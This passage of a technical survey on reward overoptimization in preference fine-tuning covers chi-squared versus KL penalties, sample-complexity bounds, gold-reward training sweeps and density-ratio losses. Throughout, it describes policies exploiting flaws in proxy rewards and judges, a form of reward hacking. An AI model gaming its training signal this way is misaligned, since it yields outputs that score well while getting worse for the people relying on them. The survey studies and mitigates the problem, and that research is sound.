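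They prove that the proxy reward minus a chi-squared term gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. A bound of this kind follows from the definition in a few lines. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, and let r be their correlation. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus a residual with variance 1 − r². Moving from the base policy to π can shift the average residual by at most √((1 − r²)·χ²), again by Cauchy–Schwarz. Therefore

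true gain ≥ (1/r)·[proxy gain − √((1 − r²)·χ²(π ‖ π_base))].

With a correlation of 0.8, the bound subtracts 0.36 standard deviations from the proxy gain when the chi-squared divergence is 0.36, and 3.8 when it is 39.6. In the second case, the bound guarantees an improvement only if the proxy gain exceeds 3.8 standard deviations.

The choice of penalty can matter even when the proxy and true rewards are almost perfectly correlated. Suppose the base policy gives a bad response 50% of the time, a good one 49.9% of the time and an exploit 0.1% of the time. Both rewards are 0 for the bad response and 1 for the good one, while the exploit has a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 0. The correlation under the base policy is then 0.99. With a KL penalty at β = 0.1, the policy that maximizes the penalized proxy reward uses the exploit 98% of the time. Even with the best β, the KL penalty yields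 good responses only 92% of the time, compared with at least 99.6% for a well-chosen chi-squared penalty. A response's density ratio grows exponentially with its proxy reward under KL but only linearly under chi-squared, so a few extreme scores can dominate under KL.

Laidlaw and colleagues apply the penalty to occupancy measures, which record how often a policy reaches each state and takes each action there. If a whole response counts as a single action, the penalty uses the same chi-squared divergence as the coverage coefficient. Their experiments covered traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and RLHF. In every environment, penalizing differences in occupancy measures gave a higher true reward than penalizing differences in actions, and chi-squared was usually less sensitive than KL to the strength of the penalty. However, they had to estimate the occupancy divergence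 by training a discriminator network on samples, which introduces estimation error into the penalty.

### Lower bounds

The sharpest lower bounds are for contextual bandits, a simplified setting in which a learner sees a context (the prompt), chooses an action (the response) and receives a reward. The data are noisy numerical ratings of responses drawn from the reference model, with true rewards between 0 and 1. Success in these theorems means doing well on the KL-penalized objective, so the target is the ideal policy π*, and C is the largest density ratio between π* and the reference model.

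Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, proved that for small enough ε, any algorithm needs on the order of

C · ln N · min(1/(βε), 1/ε²)

ratings to come within ε of the best possible score in the worst case, where N measures the size of the class of reward functions. Their own algorithm needs a number that also grows as 1/ε under single-policy coverage. It subtracts an uncertainty penalty from each estimated reward before computing the policy, so the pessimism comes from the reward estimate and not from KL.

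When rewards lie between 0 and 1, C is at most e^(1/β), and the lower bound covers values of C up to e^(1/(4β)), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.025. The worst-case data requirement is therefore exponential in 1/β for any algorithm.

In the basic hard case, the learner must estimate the reward of one response that the reference model produces with probability 1/C. Only about n/C of n ratings are of that response. Detecting a reward difference of 0.1 takes on the order of 100 ratings of it, so if C is 1,000, the learner needs about 100,000 ratings in total.

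In *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) found the exact rates for the case where a rating of one response reveals nothing about any other. With S prompts and A possible responses to each, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the unavoidable shortfall is

SAC/(βn) under a strong penalty and √(SAC/n) under a weak one.

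The switch occurs at β = √(SAC/n), where both expressions equal β. For one prompt, 100 responses, C = 10 and β = 0.1, it occurs at 100,000 ratings. Halving the shortfall requires four times as much data below that number and twice as much above it.

The hard cases also depend on the strength of the penalty. Under a strong penalty, the ideal policy spreads its probability over many responses, so the learner must estimate all their rewards correctly, and small errors add up. In the hard case, up to half of the responses have rewards slightly above or below average, and n/A ratings per response are too few to detect the difference. Under a weak penalty, the learner only has to find one of the best responses. In the hardest case, a third of the responses are tied for best and the rest are slightly worse. C is then only about 3, but the learner still needs a number of ratings proportional to A.

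Good coverage is therefore not enough by itself. There are so many possible texts that any useful guarantee for language models has to assume that a rating of one response carries information about others. Zhao and colleagues do this by replacing the number of responses with ln N.

They also found that with a chi-squared penalty, the number of ratings needed does not depend on coverage. In their simulations, changing the reference policy shifted the learning curves under KL but barely affected them under chi-squared once the sample was large enough. A chi-squared penalty keeps the ideal policy close to the reference model, so the learner loses little by knowing nothing about responses that the reference model rarely gives. Good responses that are rare under the reference model are no easier to find, but the theorem's guarantee is for the penalized objective, not the true reward.

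*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) extends the 1/ε rate from reverse-KL to forward-KL regularization.

Zhao and colleagues extend their analysis to Bradley–Terry comparisons and obtain similar 1/ε rates. Ji and colleagues cite an earlier upper bound for learning from comparisons without pessimism, as in ordinary RLHF. That bound contains an additional factor of e^(1/β), about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

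### A 1/n guarantee

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) has a more encouraging result. The paper assumes that there is a target policy π* and that raters' choices reveal its probabilities directly:

p(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = π*(y₁|x)^γ / (π*(y₁|x)^γ + π*(y₂|x)^γ).

Fitting this model gives a loss like DPO's, with γ in place of β and no reference model. For a finite policy class Π that contains π*, the fitted policy satisfies

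E[KL(π* ‖ π̂)] ≲ (C_Π/γ²)·ln(|Π|/δ)/n

with probability 1 − δ. Doubling the data halves the error. The factor 1/γ² arises because the comparisons reveal log-probabilities only after multiplication by γ. At γ = 0.1, an error in a fitted margin becomes ten times as large in the log-probabilities, and KL depends on its square.

An error that shrinks as 1/n is consistent with the exponential lower bounds because the coefficient C_Π can be exponentially large. C_Π compares reward errors on the target policy's responses with reward errors on the responses that raters saw. If the target policy mostly gives a response that appears once in a million samples, C_Π can be about a million. The bound still shrinks as 1/n, but it is useless until n is much larger than a million.

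The boundedness assumption can also introduce an exponential factor. For every policy in the class, the log-probability of each response must lie within R of the average over the rated responses. If two responses differ in log-probability by 40, R must be at least 20. The bound omits constants that, according to the paper, depend exponentially on R; for scale, e^20 is about 485 million.

The same paper compares DPO-style training with training a separate reward model. If the reward model comes from a smaller class 𝓡, and reinforcement learning then fits the policy to it, the bound becomes

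ln(|Π|/δ)/n + (C_𝓡/γ²)·ln(|𝓡|/δ)/n.

The coverage coefficient now multiplies only the size of the reward class. Suppose both coefficients are 20, γ is 0.5, ln|Π| is 1,000 and ln|𝓡| is 50. Ignoring constants and δ, the DPO-style bound is 80,000/n and the reward-model bound is 5,000/n. The labels only have to identify the reward function, and the policy can then learn from its own responses without further labels.

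Both results are upper bounds, so the method with the larger bound need not have the larger error. The paper nevertheless presents them as theoretical confirmation that RLHF outperforms DPO. Its experiments do not follow the bounds closely. On TL;DR with a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, GPT-4 preferred summaries from the model trained with the DPO-style loss to human-written ones 59% of the time, compared with 84% for reinforcement learning with a reward model. A third method, which trains the policy to reproduce the reward model's predicted preferences, also reached 84%, although it has the same basic bound as the DPO-style loss.

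### Preferences that no reward explains

Most of these guarantees assume the Bradley–Terry model. Without it, single-policy coverage is not enough. Huang and colleagues consider arbitrary preferences, including cycles, and target a policy whose worst win rate against any rival is as high as possible. They construct two problems in which such a policy's density ratio never exceeds 2, yet the data cannot distinguish the two problems. For any algorithm and any amount of data, some rival beats the learned policy at least 53% of the time on average in one of the two problems. Success requires data that cover strong rivals as well as the target policy.

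Higuchi and Suzuki avoid the problem by choosing a different target. Their method, direct density ratio optimization (DDRO), aims for the preferred distribution P⁺ itself. It assumes that the reference model is a mixture of the preferred and rejected distributions,

π_ref = t·P⁺ + (1 − t)·P⁻,

with the same share t of preferred responses for every prompt. The ratio P⁻/P⁺ then equals (π_ref/P⁺ − t)/(1 − t). DDRO replaces P⁺ in this formula with the policy and adjusts the policy until the ratio matches the data. With t = ½ in the two-response example, it ends with a policy that refuses 80% of the time.

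This target always has good coverage, since P⁺ cannot exceed π_ref/t. With t = ½, no response needs to become more than twice as likely as it is under π_ref. However, DDRO is designed to imitate the average preferred response, not to improve on it. With unlimited data, ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses would reach the same policy without any assumption about t. DDRO's potential advantage is that it also learns from the rejected responses.

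Higuchi and Suzuki prove that DDRO is consistent, meaning that it converges to P⁺ as the data grow if the policy class contains P⁺. Their bound on the squared error shrinks as 1/√n for typical model classes and requires the density ratios to stay within a fixed interval. The bound also includes the factor 1/m², where m is the smallest probability that P⁺ gives to any response it can produce. If P⁺ can produce a 200-token response whose tokens each have probability ½, this factor is at least 10^120, so the bound gives no realistic estimate of how much data DDRO needs.

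The original DDRO loss produced gradient spikes, so Higuchi and Suzuki passed each example's loss through a function that flattens large values. The consistency theorem covers only the original loss. With the modified loss, DDRO matched or beat KTO and BCO on four of five benchmarks, using models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. On paired data, DDRO did about as well as DPO or slightly better, even though it ignored the pairing.

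DPO can be trained on preferences that violate its assumptions, either because no reward function explains the preferences or because the true reward lies outside the family that the model can represent. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) analyze this case for both DPO-style training and separate reward models. They split the expected shortfall in reward into two main parts. One comes from sampling noise and shrinks as 1/n, where n is the sample size. The other is the shortfall of the best-fitting policy in the family, which more data does not reduce.

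When the model is wrong, the best fit also depends on which pairs the raters compared. DPO learned nothing from the earlier cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because raters compared the three pairs equally often. If half of all comparisons are between A and B and the rest are split evenly between the other two pairs, DPO's best fit ranks A first, then C, then B. At β = 0.1, it multiplies the odds of A against C by about 27, although raters prefer C to A nine times in ten. Even unlimited data with the same mix of pairs would not change this result.

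Ye and colleagues' remedy reduces the noise but does not change the fixed part of the error. They train a more flexible preference model, which need not assign rewards, and use it to label new pairs of responses from the reference model. Combining these labels with the human ones lowers the variance of the fitted policy when the main preference model is wrong, and makes no difference in large samples when that model is right. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, judges preferred the resulting policy's responses to those of the baselines 77–81% of the time. The theory requires many more comparisons than parameters, a condition that full fine-tuning of a billion-parameter model does not meet.

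## Training sweeps that measure overoptimization

Researchers measure overoptimization by training many copies of a model to different distances from the reference model and scoring them with a judge they trust more than the training signal. In most of these sweeps, quality rises and then falls as the distance increases.

### A gold reward in place of people

Human ratings are too expensive for hundreds of measurements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimized against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

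They did this in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Its KL divergence from the reference model is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. The other way was reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. With d standing for the square root of KL, the gain in gold reward followed

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n and R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

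where α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty strength). Gao and colleagues chose the first formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it went on to predict results up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. According to these formulas, best-of-n loses its entire gain at four times the KL of its peak, and reinforcement learning at about 7.4 times.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL is a poor way to compare different methods. Adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning only made the policy stop earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

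Larger proxies gave higher peaks and slower declines. More comparisons also helped, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL.

### DPO, IPO and SLiC on summarization

Rafailov and colleagues looked for the same curves in their 2024 study of DPO, IPO and SLiC, a third loss on the reward margin m:

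L_SLiC = E[max(0, 1 − m)].

The sweeps covered Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters at seven values of β. Each run made one pass through 92,000 human comparisons of Reddit summaries. GPT-4 then compared the policy's summaries of 256 new posts with the summaries in the dataset. At that sample size, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so a small difference between two runs could be noise. The overall pattern is more reliable because it recurs across losses and model sizes.

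Across runs, win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. With a small β, the same pattern appeared within individual runs. Most reached their best win rate in the first quarter of the epoch (about 180 steps, or 23,000 comparisons), then got worse as KL kept growing. The learning rate took 150 steps to reach its full value, so the decline began almost immediately afterward.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Their formula for best-of-n, a quadratic in d = √KL, fits about equally well. The results support √KL as a better scale for drift than KL, but they don't show whether DPO more closely resembles reinforcement learning or best-of-n.

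The smallest model drifted furthest at a given β and began to overoptimize almost immediately. The largest model was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or no decline with IPO. IPO also drifted less than the other losses at the same β, which explains at least part of its advantage.

SLiC did about as badly as DPO, which suggests that overoptimization doesn't come mainly from DPO's incentive to push margins to infinity. As Rafailov and colleagues write the losses, SLiC and IPO both have a target margin of 1, and SLiC's gradient is exactly zero beyond it. Unlike SLiC, IPO pulls margins back when they overshoot, and this may matter more than having a finite target.

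Standard training metrics did not predict quality. Rafailov and colleagues measured how often the implicit reward ranked a comparison correctly and found little or no correlation with win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The loss was no better at predicting win rate. One reason is that the same DPO loss can occur with very different amounts of drift, depending on β. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) shows pairs of runs whose losses converge while their KL divergences remain different.

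Length explains only some of the decline. The implicit reward correlated more closely with response length in smaller models and under tighter KL limits. A length penalty changed the relation between KL and win rate, but win rate still rose and then fell as KL increased. DPO and SLiC produced similar curves with a different model (Gemma 2 2B) and a different dataset (Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues).

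### Newer sweeps

In the summarization study, people supplied the labels but GPT-4 judged the results, so a disagreement between the two could look like overoptimization. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, avoided this problem by using one gold reward model to label the data and judge the results. They trained Llama-3.2-3B for two epochs on summarization. At β = 0.01, DPO peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term or a length penalty did not prevent the decline, but χPO, which adds a chi-squared penalty, did.

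Human raters saw the same pattern in reinforcement learning in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025). They rated a policy better after 79 training steps but much worse by step 158, even though its proxy reward kept rising.

Results for online DPO are more mixed. In this method, the policy writes two new responses to each prompt, a judge model picks the better one, and the policy trains on that pair with the DPO loss. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained Qwen3 policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, using judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The gold judge, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes, gave each policy an Elo rating, a score fitted to pairwise wins.

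In their β sweep, the peak gold rating rose from 357 at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002, the smallest value tested, so it did not decline at the smallest β values. However, the sweep ended after 260 steps, and the best policy's recorded KL was only about 0.9. The recorded values were also smoothed, so they cannot establish a safe limit. Gold ratings might still have declined with longer training or a smaller β.

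In longer runs at β = 0.02, policy ratings did decline with some judges. Some judges gave only a verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold judge on a fixed set of human-written stories, but their policies had lower peak ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. Their policies also fell further from peak to final rating, by 130 points on average compared with 60 for the verdict-only judges. In one comparison, a policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge rose to 803 and then fell to 501, below the final rating of 542 for a policy trained with an untrained judge of the same size.

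A judge can produce a worse policy as its accuracy improves. Raychev and colleagues saved copies of one reasoning judge during its training, and the copy with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later copy with 82.3%. As in the earlier finding about DPO's implicit reward, a separate judge's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is weak evidence about what happens once the policy starts to exploit the judge. The two groups of judges also differed in their training method, so the results do not show that reasoning caused the problem.

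The gold ratings may also be unreliable. In one setting, 94% of the best policy's stories opened with the same line. When another large model compared stories from the two kinds of training, it preferred those from policies trained with verdict-only judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to confirm the gold judge's ranking. A rising gold score may therefore hide overoptimization of the gold judge.

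The effect of policy size is also unsettled. Larger policies overoptimized less in the summarization study and about equally in the gold-reward experiments. With a reasoning judge, however, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130, the 4-billion one around step 320 and the smaller ones near the end of training. These results are not directly comparable, because a larger policy may reach the same KL in fewer steps. None of the studies trained a policy with more than 8 billion parameters.

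The hump is now well established for offline DPO with a weak penalty at these sizes. Whether it appears in online DPO depends on the judge and the length of training.

### Three explanations for the hump

If the reward were correct and training reached the ideal policy, there would be no hump. Lowering β shifts the ideal policy toward responses with higher rewards, so neither its average reward nor any win rate that increases with the reward can fall. A decline therefore means something has gone wrong, and there are three main possible causes.

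- **Overfitted labels.** The policy or reward model fits accidents of a finite sample, as when five straight wins produce an infinite margin.
- **A wrong proxy.** The reward model is wrong in ways that more data of the same kind would not correct, perhaps because it has learned to reward length.
- **Unconstrained responses.** The loss says nothing about responses outside the dataset, and training raises the probability of some bad ones.

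The shape of the curve cannot distinguish between them. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents a theorem that for best-of-n and similar methods, the true reward either changes steadily in one direction or has a single turning point. The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. For example, suppose a response is good if its proxy score lies between the 40th and 70th percentiles or in the top 1%, and bad otherwise. The chance of a good response is then 31% for n = 1, 35% for n = 2, 12% for n = 10 and almost 100% for n = 1,000, which gives two turning points. The curve does have a single peak if quality first rises and then falls as the proxy score increases. A hump shows that the highest-scoring responses are worse than those scoring somewhat lower, but it doesn't show why.

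Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and both the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed, the gold reward still increases with the proxy score. If the gold reward and the noise have equal variances, the gold reward rises on average by half as much as the proxy score. This kind of noise therefore does not explain the decline in gold reward, which they attribute mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on.

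The three explanations do make different predictions about other experiments.

| Test | Overfitted labels | Wrong proxy | Unconstrained responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several labels for each existing pair | Smaller decline | No change | No change |
| Random label errors | Larger decline | Little change | Little change |
| Loss on held-out pairs as quality falls | Rises | Need not rise | Need not rise |
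| New responses at every step, same judge | Smaller decline | Decline remains | Smaller decline |

Collecting more comparisons is a weaker test because it usually adds new prompts and responses as well as labels. A smaller decline would therefore fit both the first and third explanations.

### Evidence on unseen responses

The DPO loss depends only on the reward margin between the two responses in a pair, so training can make both less likely without changing the loss, and the lost probability goes to other responses. Rafailov and colleagues give an example with three responses. The data compare y₁ and y₂ twice, with each winning once, and never include y₃. If the reference model gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, any policy that also does so minimizes the loss. This includes a policy that gives each a probability of one half and a policy that gives nearly all the probability to y₃.

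Their general result is that infinitely many policies can minimize the loss while assigning probability to unseen responses. They describe conflicting labels as one way to meet its conditions, but even a single pair leaves the same freedom. The conflict only ensures that the best margin is finite.

They also trained a small recurrent network to choose paths through a decision tree, using a single preference between two paths. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to paths absent from the data, and repeated DPO runs distributed it differently. This shows the mechanism exists, but training on one preference is an extreme case.

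Nguyen and colleagues explain why DPO's built-in penalty does not prevent such drift. For small margins,

−log σ(m) ≈ ln 2 − m/2 + m²/8.

The second term rewards larger margins, and the third, which is squared, restrains them. If the responses come from the current policy, the gradient of the squared term is proportional to the gradient of the KL penalty in RLHF. Offline training uses responses from the reference model, so this holds only while the policy stays close to that model. In an example with four possible responses, the two gradients pointed in similar directions when β was large but could point in opposing directions when β was small.

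The remedy is to multiply each pair's loss by the density ratios of both responses, up to a cap, so that the weighted offline data approximate samples from the current policy. If both responses are ten times less likely under the policy than under the reference model, the pair's weight is 0.01. With this change, the decline at β = 0.01 disappeared and the policy settled at a KL of about 30 nats.

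That supports the third explanation, but not decisively. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their method gradually stops learning because the weights shrink during training, and stopping early would help under any of the explanations. The results at β = 0.1 are better evidence. There, their method drifted further than the alternatives and still won more comparisons, which early stopping alone would not produce.

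In the summarization study, quality began to decline during the first epoch, which is also evidence against overfitting to the labels as the cause. Every batch in that epoch contains new comparisons, so the policy has not yet trained on any label twice. A large network can still overfit to labels it has seen only once, but the loss on held-out pairs should then rise as quality falls, and the study found no strong relation between the two.

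Training on new responses does not prevent overoptimization when the judge is poor. In online DPO, the policy trains on its own latest responses and rarely sees a pair twice, yet the ratings of policies trained by reasoning judges still fell. Reinforcement learning in the gold-reward experiments also scored new responses at every step and still overoptimized. A faulty proxy is therefore enough to produce a hump. But the proxy may be faulty because its own training data were limited, so these results do not separate the first explanation from the second.

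### Evidence on labels and noise

If label errors were the main cause of the hump, removing them should remove it. Early results suggested this was the case. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) used language models as simulated raters in *AlpacaFarm*. With consistent labels, win rates kept rising as best-of-n chose from more responses. When the researchers flipped 25% of the labels at random, overoptimization appeared, as it did with human labels. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) also used a 25% error rate in its experiments.

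But overoptimization can occur without label errors. Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward clearly rose and then fell even when the labels always agreed with it. Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 examples, with either no errors or 25% of the labels flipped. Overoptimization sometimes occurred without errors, but it was stronger with them and with smaller datasets. Noise seems to make the decline start earlier or go deeper, as the first explanation predicts, but the decline must have another cause when the labels are perfect.

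Gao and colleagues also found that training the proxy for four epochs instead of one did not change the final gold score, whereas four times as many comparisons improved it substantially. If proxies were overfitting their labels, the extra epochs should have lowered the score. In the earlier χPO experiments, by contrast, the win rates of DPO policies fell steeply with additional epochs. Those policies also drifted further with each epoch, so the drift could explain the fall instead of the repeated labels.

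Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ran the largest study of data size, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. For each proxy, they varied the strength of optimization, using best-of-n with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward. This peak was roughly a constant plus a multiple of √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for a plain logarithm and 80.3% for growth in proportion to √M.

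They derived the formula from a simple model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the policy may drift by K nats, its average gain is at most

σ·√(2·min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit on data has an intuitive explanation. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the learner knows nothing about the rest, so it can do no better than choose the best relevant response among those 2M. With p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises this ceiling from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations.

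The useful amount of drift therefore grows only logarithmically with the amount of data. Five hundred times as many comparisons allow about 6.2 more nats of useful drift. This agrees with the prediction that the amount of data needed grows exponentially with drift when the rated responses come from the reference model. The experiments support the slow growth of the peak but cannot confirm the exact exponent, because several slowly rising curves fit nearly as well.

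The same theory shows that scarce data need not cause true reward to decline. If the proxy scores each response at its expected true reward given the labels, a policy's expected true reward equals its expected proxy reward, so allowing more drift cannot make the best policy worse. True reward levels off once the labels provide no more information about which responses are better. It falls only if the proxy's scores are more extreme than the labels justify or wrong in some other way.

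Label noise did not change the broad pattern. A second set of runs sampled the gold model's labels from the Bradley–Terry model, which reversed 33.6% of them. The square-root formula still explained 95.1% of the variation for the smallest proxy. Aouad and colleagues suggest that when labels are noisy, the predicted trend becomes clear only in larger samples.

These experiments selected or reweighted responses from the reference model instead of training a policy, so they provide little evidence about DPO's freedom to favor unseen responses. They also increased M by adding prompts, each with 300 separate pairs, rather than by collecting more labels for the same pairs. The most direct test of overfitting to labels would be to train DPO policies with one label per pair and with many, then compare their quality at equal KL. None of the sweeps described here did this. The gold model would have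 to sample its labels at random, as in Aouad and colleagues' noisy runs, because if it always preferred the higher-scoring response, a second label would only repeat the first.

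## Measurements of instability during training

Researchers can record gradient sizes and response probabilities at each training step to see whether noisy gradients contribute to overoptimization. Interpreting these measurements requires knowing how strongly each loss weights each preference pair.

### Density-ratio matching

Fitting a density ratio is a kind of regression. A model R stands in for the true ratio r = P/Q, and the loss penalizes the difference between them. Kim and colleagues use a Bregman divergence as the penalty. For a strictly convex function h, this is the gap at r between the curve h and its tangent at R:

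B_h(r, R) = h(r) − h(R) − h′(R)(r − R).

The gap is zero only when R = r. Its average over Q contains the unknown r in two places, but neither is a problem. The term h(r) doesn't depend on the model, and the average of r·h′(R) over Q is the average of h′(R) over P. The remaining loss needs only samples:

E_Q[h′(R)·R − h(R)] − E_P[h′(R)].

This is the negative of the variational lower bound on an f-divergence, with f = h and critic T = h′(R), so matching a ratio and estimating a divergence are the same calculation.

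For preferences, let Q be the distribution S of pairs with the preferred response first, and let P be the swapped version S′. The true ratio for a pair is the raters' odds against the response that won. The model's ratio is R = e^(−m), where m is the reward margin, so R is below 1 when the policy ranks the pair correctly. Swapping a pair turns R into 1/R, which lets both averages run over the same dataset. The result is the loss for Bregman preference optimization (BPO):

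L_BPO = E_S[h′(R)·R − h(R) − h′(1/R)].

DPO is the logistic case, h(R) = ½[R ln R − (1 + R) ln(1 + R)]. The first two terms of the loss then add up to ½ ln(1 + R), and the third term equals the same amount. The three terms together equal ln(1 + e^(−m)), which is −log σ(m).

With unlimited data and a flexible enough policy, every h leads to the same optimal policy. The choice of h affects how hard each pair pulls on the way there. Differentiating the loss with respect to the margin gives the pair's weight,

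w(R) = R²·h″(R) + h″(1/R)/R.

The table compares DPO with two classical ratio estimators: the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP), where h = R ln R − R, and least-squares importance fitting (LSIF), where h = (R − 1)².

| Loss | Weight | Margin −3 (wrong) | Margin 0 | Margin 3 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | R/(1 + R) | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| KLIEP | 1 + R | 21 | 2 | 1.05 |
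| LSIF | 2R² + 2/R | 807 | 4 | 40 |

As a pair's ranking gets worse, the logistic weight levels off at 1, the KLIEP weight grows like R and the LSIF weight grows like R². The right-hand column matters more as training proceeds, because training moves pairs in that direction. There, DPO's weight shrinks and KLIEP's settles at 1, but LSIF's grows like e^m. Under LSIF, a pair therefore affects the policy more as its ranking improves, and with one label per pair, no opposing label offsets this.

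Kim and colleagues saw very large gradients when R became small, so they clipped R at a minimum of 0.01, which corresponds to a margin of 4.6. A pair beyond that margin contributes no gradient, so the clip makes these losses saturate, as DPO already does. With this clip and β = 0.1, KLIEP and LSIF both trained successfully on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. KLIEP's responses beat the dataset's preferred responses 48.5% of the time and LSIF's did so 50.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for DPO. Unbounded weights are therefore manageable, at least with a small β and a clip.

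*TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applies ratio matching to individual tokens. The two tokens being compared follow different prefixes, so a normalizing factor like Z(x) no longer cancels as it does in DPO. One version of the method trains a small extra network to estimate this factor.

### The same minimum at a different gradient scale

Basu's power divergence (BA) has a parameter λ that connects KLIEP (λ = 0) to LSIF (λ = 1). Its weight is

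(λ + 1)·(R^(λ+1) + R^(−λ)).

Kim and colleagues' scaled version, SBA, replaces the factor λ + 1 with ¼, so that every pair starts with the same weight as in DPO. For a given λ, the scaled and unscaled losses differ only by the constant factor 4(λ + 1). They therefore have the same minimum and the same relative weights, but training with them went very differently. The table gives win rates against preferred responses for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

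| λ | BA (%) | SBA (%) | Ratio of BA to SBA gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49.0 | 48.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 48.5 | 53.5 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 52.5 | 6 |
| 1 | 50.5 | 56.5 | 8 |
| 1.2 | Failed | 57.0 | 8.8 |
| 1.5 | Failed | 53.5 | 10 |
| 2 | Failed | 47.0 | 12 |
| 3 | Failed | 46.0 | 16 |

"Failed" means that training produced invalid numbers. Kim and colleagues attribute this to excessively large gradients. In their logs, BA's gradient norm rises with λ, while SBA's stays close to DPO's. The failures are clear, but the differences in win rate are uncertain because each win rate comes from 100 prompts and has a standard error of about 5 points.

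The explanation may also be incomplete, because the runs used RMSprop, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradient. This should mostly cancel a constant factor in the gradient, so the failures may involve another step that depends on scale, such as numerical overflow. Either way, comparing two losses at one learning rate can reflect their scale more than their shape. A run that fails with an unbounded loss is therefore weak evidence for the variance theorem unless the comparison also matches gradient scale.

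### Falling probability of preferred responses

DPO training often lowers the probability of the preferred response while lowering that of the rejected response even faster. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. The paper describes it as benign if the lost probability goes to equally good responses and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

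Preference training can make the preferred response less likely, even with a single prompt and two one-word responses. When the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 on average over ten runs, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the words that became more likely included "No" and "Never". In other cases the shift was harmless, for example from "Yes" to the same word with a space in front.

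A language model turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden embedding. Each token also has a vector, its unembedding, and the token's score is the inner product of the two. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction W₊ − W₋, the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's. This also raises the score of every other token whose unembedding points in that direction, even if the token doesn't appear in the data.

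As a one-dimensional example, suppose the unembeddings measure how affirmative a word is, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden embedding by a multiple of −1 − (−2) = 1, toward affirmation. If the model starts with 90% on "No" and 5% on each of the others, a shift of 2 leaves it with 25% on "No", 0.2% on "Never" and 75% on "Yes". The log odds of "No" against "Never" have risen by 2, which lowers the loss.

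For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score from the hidden embeddings. With H₊ and H₋ standing for the sums of the hidden embeddings over the preferred and rejected responses, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

CHES = ⟨H₊, H₋⟩ − ‖H₊‖².

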